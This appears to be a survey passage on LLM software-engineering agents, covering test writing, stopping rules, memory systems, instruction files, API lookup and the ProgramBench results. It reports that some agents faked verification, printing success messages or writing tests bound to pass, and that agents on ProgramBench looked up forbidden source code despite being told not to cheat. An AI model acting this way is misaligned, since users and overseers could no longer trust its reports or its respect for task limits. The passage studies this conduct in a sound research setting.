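*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result by changing only whether the agent wrote new test files. The study covered 5,000 runs of mini-SWE-agent on Verified. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 83.6% of tasks and resolved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% and resolved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% but resolved only 63.4%. Because the models differ in general ability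 as well as in how often they write tests, the researchers also changed the prompt for four models and repeated all 500 tasks.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Resolved before | Resolved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write new tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
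| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write new tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the changes in the number resolved was statistically significant, but the plausible range for Kimi ran from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so discouraging tests may have done some harm. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 tasks it had previously missed and failed on 27 others it had previously solved, which could be ordinary variation between runs. The agents could still run the project's existing tests and try out code at the command line, so this study provides less evidence about execution in general than Lin and colleagues' experiment does.

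All five models that wrote enough of the new files to analyse used more print statements than assertions, which check a value automatically, so many of the files were not tests in the usual sense. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, averaged about 20 print statements and five assertions in the tasks it resolved. A printed value can give a model useful information about the code, but a print statement doesn't fail when the value is wrong, so the model has to detect the error itself.

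Liu and colleagues' plan experiments seem to point the other way, since leaving out the reproduction phase hurt all four models. Three of those models were older or smaller than most in Chen and colleagues' study and may have needed the tests more. The incomplete plan itself may also have caused some of the harm.

### When to stop testing

An agent often keeps working after its tests pass. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured what this extra work achieves. From about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models, they recovered the patch as it stood after each command and graded it with the hidden tests. Without rerunning the models, they could then calculate what an agent would have submitted if it had stopped earlier.

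After its first passing test run, Qwen3.6-27B issued 18 more commands on average. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of such agent runs in mini-SWE-agent and 66% in SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, the model ended up submitting the patch it already had at the first passing test run in 80–87% of cases.

The researchers tried stopping the agent once the tests had passed twice on the same patch. In 386 new runs, this cut the cost by 23% and lowered the resolve rate by one percentage point. They had planned in advance to test whether the loss was less than two points, but the result was not precise enough to show this.

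The loss from a stopping rule is the product of three quantities:

loss in resolve rate = *r* · *u* · *δ*

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those runs in which the agent would later have changed its patch, and *δ* is the net benefit of those changes. Suppose the rule stops 60% of runs and the agent would have changed its patch in a quarter of them. If 30% of these changes turn a wrong patch into a correct one and 10% do the reverse, *δ* is 0.2. The loss is then 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.2, or three percentage points.

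The same rule can therefore suit one harness better than another. SWE-agent changed its patch after the stopping point in 40% of the stopped runs and lost 2.8 points, while mini-SWE-agent did so in 10% and lost 0.3. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early improved the result. A designer can measure *r* and *u* from ordinary runs but needs reliable tests to estimate *δ*.

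Yang and colleagues also used the agent's tests to choose which patch to submit. If the agent had changed its patch after the last passing test run, they submitted the version that had passed. This gained 1.3 or 0.3 points, depending on how they extracted the patches for grading.

### Why an agent's tests miss its own mistakes

Newer models still have trouble checking their own work. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) had ten agents build software features in two to ten stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. The agents could run any tests they liked but did not see the results of the hidden ones. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed the first stage in 83.6% of the 73 tasks but produced a fully working feature in only 49.3%. Across all ten agents, when a stage had failed, the agent did not notice the error during the next stage in 94.9% of cases. The agents' tests rarely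 covered what they had built in earlier stages.

A test of the right behaviour can still miss a bug if its expected result is wrong. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions in finite element analysis, a numerical method engineers use to simulate how structures deform. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the calculation meant to check it shared an error or an unchecked assumption. More tests with the same flaw would also have passed, like the second test in the illustration, which repeats the first one's mistake.

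Agents can also choose examples that are too easy. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote programs that judge whether a solution to a task is acceptable. Sixteen of these programs imposed a condition that the task did not justify. In eight cases, the agent had tested its program only with solutions that met that condition. For one Django task, the agent tried a valid fix in `query.py` but none in an `__init__.py` file, so it never discovered that its program wrongly restricted where a fix could go. Testing with bad solutions would not have helped, because the program could reject them for the wrong reason.

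One remedy is to decide on the expected result before looking at what the patch produces. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) builds this into a review prompt that the harness can send up to three times after the agent submits a patch. The prompt's instructions are to restate the issue, work out the correct result from the issue's text and never from the current code's output, and then look for inputs that break the patch. The model could still misread the issue the same way when writing the patch and when reviewing it, so a test from the person who reported the bug would be stronger evidence.

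## Giving the agent a memory

An agent can use a test result or diagnosis only while that information is in its context window. Long runs overflow the window, and each new task normally starts with no record of the last one. Memory within a run records what the agent has already read, tried and concluded. Memory carried between tasks stores experience from earlier issues in the same project. Project instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` give every new session the project's commands and conventions.

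RepairAgent, which ran on an old model, fixed far fewer bugs when it had no lasting memory. Current harnesses usually keep the whole conversation in the context window and shorten it when space runs out, so a separate memory is worth adding only if it works better than that.

### PMCoder, a memory tied to a plan

In *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution*, Zhang, Zhang and Huang (2026) added a planner and a memory to the mini-SWE-agent loop. They released the system, PMCoder, in August 2026.

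At the start of a run, PMCoder uses one model call to split the issue into sub-tasks and assign each to one of four phases: exploration, hypothesis, implementation or verification. It then uses fixed rules to track the phase without further model calls. Reading files counts as exploration, running a diagnostic command as hypothesis, editing as implementation, and running tests as verification. PMCoder moves to a later phase immediately but waits for repeated evidence before moving back.

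The memory stores every message in the run, along with which files the agent's command touched and whether it edited them. PMCoder retrieves up to 20,000 tokens during exploration, when the agent needs a broad view, and up to 12,000 during implementation. It always includes the task and the latest messages, then uses this score to choose older ones:

score(*v*) = λ · relevance(*v*) − (1 − λ) · max similarity(*v*, *u*)

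Here *v* is a candidate message, the maximum is over all messages *u* already selected, and λ is 0.7. By default, relevance gives equal weight to overlap with keywords from the current sub-task and closeness in a graph of files. Rare words count for more in the overlap, and the graph links files through imports and through their use together in the run.

Suppose one message has a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to something already selected, while another has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2. The first scores 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29 and the second scores 0.42 − 0.06 = 0.36, so PMCoder picks the second, which is less relevant but adds more new information.

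The stored record also shows when the agent is stuck. After the first ten steps, PMCoder replans if commands keep failing (the threshold is five), or if the agent has edited one file six times, read files 15 times without editing, or repeated one action eight times. It marks the current sub-task as failed and adds recovery sub-tasks, such as restoring the edited files and retrying the fix from a clean copy. It then waits at least eight steps before replanning. PMCoder adds all of this as text to the end of the latest tool result, and the model can ignore it.

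In one Django issue, command output stayed in a buffer because a wrapper class never passed on the call to flush it. PMCoder and the baseline agent both found this cause, but the baseline later decided it could not modify Django's core classes and patched the wrong file. PMCoder broke the right file with a bad edit. Its memory then retrieved the earlier diagnosis and advice to restore the file, and the second attempt worked. PMCoder solved this issue in two of three runs and the baseline in none.

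Zhang and colleagues also wanted to avoid advancing the plan based only on the model's claims. They had examined the first nine pilot runs they found that ended with a claim of a verified fix, and saw two kinds of fabricated verification. Some agents printed a success message without running a relevant test. Others wrote tests that were bound to pass because they checked only what the patched code already did. Nine runs selected this way can't show how common the problem is, and the researchers don't claim they do.

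When PMCoder has a script that reproduces the issue, it reruns the script after edits and doesn't count verification as complete while the issue still occurs. The model wrote these scripts in advance from the issue text, and the researchers kept only those that showed the failure on the unrepaired code. This left scripts for 185 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

Using Qwen3-Coder-30B, PMCoder resolved an average of 167.3 of the 500 issues over three runs, compared with 142.3 for the baseline. Its worst run (164) beat the baseline's best (144). PMCoder repeated failed commands half as often, and the share of runs that exhausted the context window fell from 6.7% to 3.0%. It hardly helped with the 45 issues that would take a person more than an hour. In the first run, it solved two of them and the baseline solved none. Memory can stop a model from losing fixes it is able to find, but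 does little to improve its ability to find them.

The researchers also ran planning and memory separately, again three times each:

| Average issues resolved (of 500) | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Without planning | 142.3 | 150.7 |
| With planning | 148.7 | 167.3 |

Planning alone increased the number of resolved issues by 6.3, and memory alone increased it by 8.3. Together they increased it by 25, which is 10.3 more than the 14.7 expected if their effects were additive. This interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.011).

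However, the full system also had the reproduction checks, which the baseline lacked. In the first pair of runs, PMCoder gained 19 issues among the 185 with a script and only 12 among the 315 without one, so part of the apparent interaction may come from the checks. In single runs with other models, the full system gained 16 issues with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 14 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

### A reminder that made no measurable difference

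*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, November 2026) tested a simpler memory within a run and found no effect. The agent used Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, in a harness that shortens the conversation once a prompt reaches about 14,000 tokens. A helper agent explores the code and reports to the coding agent, which can lose those reports when the harness shortens the conversation, so Renor put the helper's latest finding back into the coding agent's instructions.

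On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it. Renor then added 50 tasks, and the result reversed, with 18 solved with the reminder and 23 without. Over all 98 tasks, the totals were 47 with the reminder and 48 without. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 8.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.3, so the study can't rule out an improvement as large as PMCoder's five points. The study also gives a useful measure of noise, because nine of the first 48 tasks (19%) changed outcome when Renor ran the agent on them twice without memory.

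The agent could also write notes to itself, but it did so in only six of the first 48 memory runs. The extra instructions also took up space in the context window. On one of the two computer set-ups used for those tasks, the harness had to shorten the conversation 45 times with the reminder and 23 times without it. PMCoder doesn't rely on the agent to write notes because it records everything automatically. The lost space matters less for PMCoder because its model had a context window twice as large.

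### Reusing experience from earlier tasks

*SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for carrying memory from one task to another. The benchmark combines 1,100 tasks from existing benchmarks with 376 others connected to them by references on GitHub. An agent first attempted the 1,100 tasks, and the records of those attempts became the memory for the 376 related tasks.

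On a smaller set of 99 related tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 26.3% without memory. It resolved 34.3% when the researchers chose the right earlier attempt and gave it a summary, averaging about 217 tokens, but only 27.3% when they gave it the full record of the same attempt. When the agent had to choose from the summaries itself, its rate fell to 22.2%. On all 376 tasks, the summaries the researchers chose improved the rates of all five agents in the study by between one and five percentage points.

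These gains may overstate what memory can do for a new bug. For at least 113 of the 376 related tasks, a single pull request resolved both the issue and its earlier counterpart. In those cases, a good summary of the earlier attempt could describe the fix that the agent needed.

In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) also failed to reproduce the gain from ideal summaries, using the same 99 tasks and model in a different harness. The agent resolved 23 tasks with the ideal summary and 23 without any memory. The original gain was eight tasks in a single run, so it may have been partly luck or depended on the harness.

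REM, the system that these researchers built, breaks memory between tasks into three decisions:

- **What to store.** A model call condenses each earlier run, typically 55,000 to 170,000 tokens long, into a document of about 270 tokens. The document records how the agent located the fault, what caused it, how the fix worked and how the agent checked it.
- **When to recall.** A similarity search finds the five documents closest to the new issue, a model call picks one, and the agent reads it at the start. A longer record of the earlier edits and checks appears only after the agent's first failed test or check.
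- **What to forget.** The longer record disappears after one turn, while the short document stays for the whole run.

Over three runs of the 99 tasks, REM resolved 27.6% and the agent without memory resolved 24.9%. REM did better in all three runs, but a difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.22). The cost saving was clearer, at 17% measured in tokens weighted by price, and the average time per task fell from 11.9 to 8.8 minutes.

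Most of the benefit came from the short document, which alone let the agent resolve 26.9% at the same cost. Keeping the longer record in view for the rest of the run lowered the rate from 27.6% to 24.9%, and supplying it to every run at the first edit lowered it to 25.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment gives stronger support for the choice of what to store than for the rules for recalling and forgetting it.

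REM's effect also varied with the strength of the model. REM's designers compared five models, with one run of each. The short document added one to four points for the three models that resolved 31.3% or less without memory. The two strongest models lost between 2.0 and 9.1 points with every form of memory tested, including a document from the ideal earlier run. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The researchers suggest that another run's account displaces the reasoning of a model that would have found the fault anyway. With only one run per model, the size of the loss is uncertain, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a memory tuned on one model will help a stronger one.

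### Tasks rescued and tasks harmed

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm from memory separately from the benefit. It combines 555 target tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 4,869 tasks from the same repositories, each of which predates its target. Engineers checked how useful each earlier task would be, and reviewers removed those that revealed the solution. To save money, the experiments used only the Verified part, which has 344 target tasks and 2,987 earlier ones. The agent was Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the researchers blocked web sources that might contain the fixes.

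They selected 133 target tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three runs without memory, and 50 that it had solved in at least two. For each target, the agent worked through a history of earlier tasks in order while a memory system built its store, then attempted the target three times. A relevant history contained only related tasks, while a noisy history also contained unrelated ones. The table gives averages over five memory systems. A rescued task is one that the agent solved with memory but not without it, and a harmed task is the reverse.

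| Tasks | History | Rescued | Harmed | Resolved without memory | Resolved with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually failed | Relevant | 11.7% | 7.1% | 35.3% | 39.9% |
| Usually failed | Noisy | 11.5% | 8.0% | 35.3% | 38.8% |
| Usually solved | Relevant | 3.4% | 2.5% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Usually solved | Noisy | 3.2% | 3.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% |

Unrelated history barely reduced the number of rescues, but it increased the harm. If the 50 solved tasks are typical of the 211 in that group, memory would raise the resolve rate on all 344 tasks by about 2.3 points with relevant history and 1 point with noisy history.

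Ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of the rescues and some of the harm. In fresh runs without memory, the agent solved 35.3% of the tasks it had "usually failed". The researchers therefore examined by hand the failures on the 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three of those runs. In 115 failed attempts, they could see that memory had influenced the decision that went wrong. The most common mistake was applying an old solution to the wrong component or stage, often after the agent had already found the right file. Related history was also risky, because an old fix could rest on assumptions that no longer held.

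The researchers also gave the agent the full records of its earlier runs, without a memory system to condense or select them. The agent took about 34% fewer steps on average than it did with no memory. It searched and read less, presumably because the records showed what it had already looked at and which attempts had failed, details that condensed memories tend to omit. However, the success rate was about the same as with the memory systems, and on tasks the agent usually failed, input rose from 6.5 million tokens per run to between 16 and 33 million. REM's experiments showed the same trade-off. A full record of the ideal earlier run cut the average from 70 turns to 50 but raised the weighted cost by 70%, and the agent solved only one more task.

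*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests separately whether past experience helps an agent and whether memory systems can find it. Each of its 111 tasks comes with an earlier experience that helped a reference model. Supplying that experience directly to five other models raised the resolve rate of four by 1.1 to 4.5 points, though none of the gains was statistically clear. Four existing memory systems, each tested with three models, then had to build a memory from the same history and search it. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the agent did no better than without memory.

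### Whether agents obey project instructions

Developers have put instruction files for agents in more than 60,000 public repositories. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) report in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* that these files mostly cover build commands, architecture and implementation details. The researchers checked whether real commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex followed such instructions. They had a model write a checking script for each instruction whose effect would be visible in a commit, and found relevant commits for 2,053 instructions. They left out instructions such as "run the linter", since the finished code doesn't show whether the agent did it.

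On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, which makes such extremes more likely. In a manual check, only 67 of 94 scripts tested what the instruction required, so the average is a rough estimate.

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems by testing a single, easily checked rule. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one line to the instruction files of 86 tasks, requiring the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

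| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment..." | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function..." | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without..." | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two Claude models ran in Claude Code and the two open models in Qwen Code, so the large gap between the pairs could come from the harness. Conditional wording did worse than a direct instruction with all four models, though the difference for Qwen3-Coder-Next was too small to be meaningful. Each style was tested with only one sentence, so the exact words may matter as much as the style. Even with the best combination, the agent broke the rule in more than a fifth of sessions.

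Agents seem to follow instructions more readily when the instructions help them do the job. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found that agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times otherwise.

Following an instruction file becomes a problem when the file is out of date. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarises an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. The same paper describes ContextCov, a system that turns written rules into automatic checks outside the model. It reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. It is therefore better to enforce a rule that must always hold with a check in the harness.

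### Whether the instructions improve results

An agent can follow a file's instructions without solving more tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents on a benchmark they built of 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories that already had instruction files. Compared with having no file, files written by the projects' developers raised the resolve rate by an average of 2.4 points, and files written by a model lowered it by two points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model's.

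Model-written files increased the cost by 23% on this benchmark and by 20% on SWE-bench Lite. Agents with an instruction file ran more tests and read more of the code. Many of the files included an overview of the code base, but agents with a file did not reach the relevant code any sooner than agents without one.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared having no context file, having the file in every prompt, and having project notes that the agent could look up. Claude Code resolved 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of attempts under these conditions, and Codex resolved 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. Khatri also found that when an attempt failed only a few tests, the agent had typically made a mistake in the implementation or chosen the wrong design, and knowing more about the project would not have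 helped.

One project's file, which warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did save time. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This result covers only five tasks, and Khatri found it after the main analysis, but an agent can't easily learn how long a test suite takes by reading code.

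Hidden tests measure only part of what these files are for. A project may use them to require a certain style or forbid edits to generated files, and a patch can break both rules and still pass the tests. A file can therefore help a team without raising the resolve rate.

### When to attach a memory and how to test it

Memory within a run is worth trying when trajectories show the agent repeating failed commands, losing an earlier diagnosis or running out of context. The harness should record the notes, since Renor's agent seldom wrote them. For short runs, a memory mostly adds text.

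Memory between tasks is most promising when an agent works repeatedly on related parts of one project and still fails often. Each stored fix should include the conditions under which it worked, so the agent can check whether they still apply. The strongest models should work without this memory until a trial shows that it helps. An instruction file for commands, slow tests and conventions that aren't evident from the code adds little enough overhead to be worth keeping, provided someone updates it.

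A fair test of memory changes only the memory and keeps the model, harness, tasks and budget the same. It uses only experience from before each task and leaves out anything that contains the solution. *VibeMemBench* adds a control in which the agent receives everyday sentences with no software content in place of a memory. The three models tested this way did slightly worse than with no memory, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gains from useful experience. Any comparison of resource use should include building and searching the memory, which the benchmark's token counts leave out.

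The trial also needs enough tasks. If the agent attempts each task once with memory and once without, the smallest difference it has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 · √(*d* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the two attempts. With *d* at 0.19, the rate that Renor measured between identical runs, 48 tasks can reveal only a difference of about 18 points. Detecting ten points takes about 150 tasks, which agrees with the 120 to 200 that Khatri estimated by simulation. Detecting five points, the size of PMCoder's gain, takes about 600, more than there are in SWE-bench Verified. Averaging several attempts at each task lowers that number, and two sets of attempts without memory are enough to estimate *d* before the trial begins.

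## Generating new code: looking up interfaces and building whole programs

Code that an agent adds to a project usually has to call code that someone else wrote. A library's application programming interface (API) is the set of functions it offers to other programs, including their names, arguments and return values. A model that writes a call from memory can get any of these wrong. In repair, the project often contains a correct call to copy, as it did for RepairAgent's bug in the Closure project, but new code may be the first in the project to use a function.

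### Calls to functions that do not exist

*ToolCoder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical failure. CodeGen-2B, a model with two billion parameters, wrote a program that called a `count` function in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays. NumPy has no such function, so the program crashes when it reaches the call. The name is a reasonable guess, because Python lists have a `count` method and NumPy has a `count_nonzero` function. Calling a function that has been removed causes the same crash. For example, pandas 2.0 removed the `append` method from its tables, but a model that learned from older code may still call it.

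A model can also choose a function that exists but does the wrong thing. In another example, the task needed a single number, and CodeGen-2B called `df.sum()`, which returns a separate total for each column of a table. Python raises no error at that line, so only checking the result would reveal the mistake.

On test problems for NumPy and pandas, CodeGen-2B chose a wrong or non-existent function more than 26% of the time. For private libraries, which no public training data covers, the rate was above 90%. These figures are a poor guide to current agents because they come from a small 2022 model that wrote its programs without running them. An agent that runs its code gets an error as soon as it calls a function that doesn't exist.

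Invented packages are more dangerous than invented functions. If a model imports a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name, and the agent may then install harmful code. Running the program doesn't protect against this, because a package can execute code during installation. A harness can reduce the risk by limiting installation to the project's existing dependencies and asking a person to approve any new package.

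### ToolCoder, a model trained to search first

ToolCoder trains a model to search for a suitable function before it writes the call. Zhang and colleagues took nearly 60,000 Python functions from GitHub and had ChatGPT insert a search, made up of a query and its answer, before library calls. For example, the query before a call to `np.reshape` described a function that gives an array a new shape without changing its data, and the answer was `np.reshape`. The researchers filtered the results and fine-tuned two sizes of CodeGen on the remaining 53,000 functions.

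A search by the trained model has four steps:

1. The model writes a marker that opens a search, followed by a query.
2. The harness pauses the model and runs the query. For a public library it searches selected websites, and for a private one it searches the documentation by keyword.
3. The harness inserts the name of the first function it finds.
4. The model continues writing, normally with a call to that function. The harness deletes the search from the finished program.

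The table gives the percentage of problems that the smaller, 350-million-parameter model solved on its first attempt. TorchData is a newer library that does not appear in the training data.

| Version | NumPy | pandas | TorchData |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.5 | 16.7 | 4.6 |
| Trained on ordinary code, without searches | 19.4 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| ToolCoder with search switched off | 33.8 | 20.2 | 6.0 |
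| ToolCoder | 35.6 | 22.8 | 7.4 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the search tool as essential, but on NumPy it contributed only 1.9 of the 17.1 points gained. With search switched off, the model still wrote a query and then supplied the function name itself. Describing the required function before naming it seems to account for most of the gain. Some of ChatGPT's knowledge of NumPy may also have passed to the smaller model through the queries. On TorchData, search contributed half of the gain, but that half was only 1.4 points, which is less than one of the 50 problems.

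The wording of the query mattered a great deal. When the harness searched with the whole problem description instead of a query from the model, the NumPy score fell to 14.1%, below the original model's score.

ToolCoder improved results only slightly on private libraries. The researchers tested it on two existing benchmarks that use versions of NumPy and pandas with renamed keywords, so that no model could have seen the names. Even the larger ToolCoder solved only 6.9% of the problems for the renamed NumPy and 3.0% for the renamed pandas, compared with 5.9% and 1.6% for the original model. One likely reason is that the search returned only a function's name, so the model still had to guess the arguments.

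### CodeAgent, lookup inside a repository

The same group at Peking University then turned to code that has to fit into an existing project. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeAgent*, cite an earlier finding that more than 70% of functions in open-source projects depend on other code. Their benchmark has 101 functions and classes from Python projects, with an average length of 57 lines and about three dependencies each. CodeAgent gives the model five tools:

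- **Web search** returns a summary of relevant pages. It blocks sites that might contain the answer.
- **Documentation reading** searches the project's documentation for a class or function name.
- **Symbol lookup** lists the names defined in a file, or returns the source code of a named class or function.
- **Format checking** finds and corrects problems such as bad indentation.
- **Code execution** runs a program in the project's environment and returns the output or error.

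In one task, the model had to write a class with methods named `set_params` and `summary`. It used symbol lookup to find the parent class, which already had both methods. The model concluded that its new class could inherit them and only needed its own version of a third method, `_kernel`. Without the tools, the same model could not look up the parent class and wrote an incorrect solution.

GPT-4 solved 21.8% of the tasks from the documentation alone. It solved 34.7% when it chose its tools freely in the ReAct pattern, and 37.6%, only three more tasks, when it had to use them in a fixed order, from web search to code execution. When it first divided each task into a plan of subtasks, it solved only 25.7%. Vicuna-13B, the weakest of the nine models, did not improve with the tools.

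The researchers also removed one tool at a time, letting GPT-3.5 choose freely among the rest. There were 101 tasks, so one percentage point is about one task.

| Version | Tasks solved | Average uses of the tool per task |
|---|---|---|
| All five tools | 30.7% | – |
| No web search | 27.7% | 0.30 |
| No documentation reading | 26.7% | 0.84 |
| No symbol lookup | 22.8% | 2.45 |
| No format checking | 29.7% | 0.17 |
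| No code execution | 29.7% | 0.22 |
| No tools | 19.8% | – |

Symbol lookup mattered most, which makes sense because the generated code must call other parts of the project. The result for code execution is weaker evidence of how useful the tool is than it appears, because GPT-3.5 ran its code in about one of every five tasks, so removing the tool could not change much. A model that tested its programs regularly might perform far worse without it.

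### Documentation tools and the command line

A current agent with a shell can do most of what CodeAgent's tools do. It can search the project with grep, open the source code of an installed library, or use Python to print a function's documentation. Unlike web search results, documentation found this way reliably matches the installed version. An agent that follows a web page written for an older version of pandas may call a function that has since been removed.

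Agents can also look up documentation through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server for documentation lists each tool's name, a short explanation of it and the arguments it accepts. The harness passes these descriptions to the model, the model outputs a structured call, and the server returns the result.

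Tool descriptions take up space in the context window even when the agent never uses the tools, unless the harness loads them on demand. A shell needs only one description, and the agent can combine commands, for example to cut a long page down to the relevant function before reading it. The agent can also write small programs to use as temporary tools. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, distinguish these from the tools that the harness supplies and consider them relatively underexplored. But a shell gives the agent much more power than it needs for a lookup, whereas an MCP server can offer a single read-only search.

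Experiments that compare whole harnesses provide only indirect evidence about whether to give an agent documentation through an MCP server or through the shell. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex and 50.5% in a harness with only a command line. Two smaller versions of the model had larger gaps, of 12.4 and 14.7 points. However, Codex also gives the model a shell, and OpenAI may have trained its models to work in Codex. In Xu and colleagues' study of security patches, by contrast, Claude Code did better with general tools than another agent did with structured ones. Neither experiment tested MCP, and both involved repair. A direct test would give one model the same documentation both ways and keep the rest of the harness the same.

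Until such a test favours one route, the shell is the simpler choice for documentation already on disk. MCP makes more sense for information held by a separate service, such as a company's internal documentation with its own access rules.

### How ProgramBench sets and grades its tasks

Looking up functions helps an agent add to a program whose structure already exists. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can design and write the whole program. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The originals range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database, the FFmpeg video tool and the PHP interpreter. The median original has 8,635 lines of code.

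The agent can run the original program any number of times but cannot read its contents. It has no internet access and must choose the programming language, files and functions itself. It submits source code along with a script that builds the program. In the first experiments, each run was limited to six hours and 1,000 steps.

To create the tests for a task, another agent explored the original program with access to its source code. It recorded what the program did with particular inputs and turned the results into tests, which check, for example, that a given command prints certain text or creates a certain file. The agent tracked which lines of the original its tests had run and kept writing tests to reach the rest. The researchers then discarded any test that the original did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. The median task has 770 tests, all hidden from the agent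 that rebuilds the program.

Because the tests check only behaviour, a solution in Python can pass even if the original is in Rust. They don't measure speed or memory use, so a much slower program can pass too. On a sample of 100 projects, the tests ran an average of 79.7% of the original's lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Even with this coverage, a program could pass every test and still differ from the original on an input the tests don't include.

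A task counts as resolved only if every test passes and there is no sign of cheating, so a program can do nearly everything right and still count as unresolved. If each of 770 tests had an independent 99% chance of passing, a program would pass them all about once in 2,300 attempts. At 99.9%, it would do so 46% of the time. Real failures are not independent, since one missing feature can cause many tests to fail, so these figures only illustrate how strict the standard is.

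The researchers banned internet access after first allowing it and telling the agents not to cheat. Under that setup, a panel of nine model judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so blocking access was more reliable than detecting violations afterwards.

### The first results

None of the nine models tested in May 2026 resolved any task. Yang and colleagues also counted the tasks on which a model passed at least 95% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did this on 3.0% of tasks, Opus 4.6 on 2.5%, Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, and the other six models on none. Small tools such as the file manager nnn were easier for all the models than large systems such as FFmpeg.

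The models rarely ran out of time, and in 98.1% of runs the agent itself decided to submit. GPT-5.4 stopped after a median of 17 commands and wrote nearly all of its code in one step. In 39.5% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands and made about 18 changes to existing files per run. Running more commands was not enough by itself, since Opus 4.7 did better than Sonnet with a median of 157 commands and at about a seventh of the cost.

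Solutions that passed at least three-quarters of the tests had a median of 1,173 lines in three files, while the originals had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Some of the missing lines presumably belong to features that the model left out, and shorter code isn't necessarily worse. But a program in a few long files is likely to be harder for someone else to extend. In an interview with Snorkel AI, Yang said that even a model scoring 80% would leave room for improvement if it put everything in single Python files.

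The originals are public projects, so a model may remember their source code. To make copying from memory harder, the researchers repeated the experiment and required a different programming language from the original's. Scores fell for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and hardly changed for the rest. The Opus models may have scored lower because they could rely less on memory, or because they are worse at some of the languages they had to switch to. The rise for the GPT models suggests that they had not been choosing the best language for the task.

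### Where the best agents stand now

The score stayed at zero for only about a week. On 12 May 2026, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at two effort settings, once in C and once in Python. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives that model a score of 7%, which would be 14 of the 200 tasks, and ranks it third among 66 models. Agents can now rebuild some of these programs completely, but even a model near the top of the ranking fails on the great majority.

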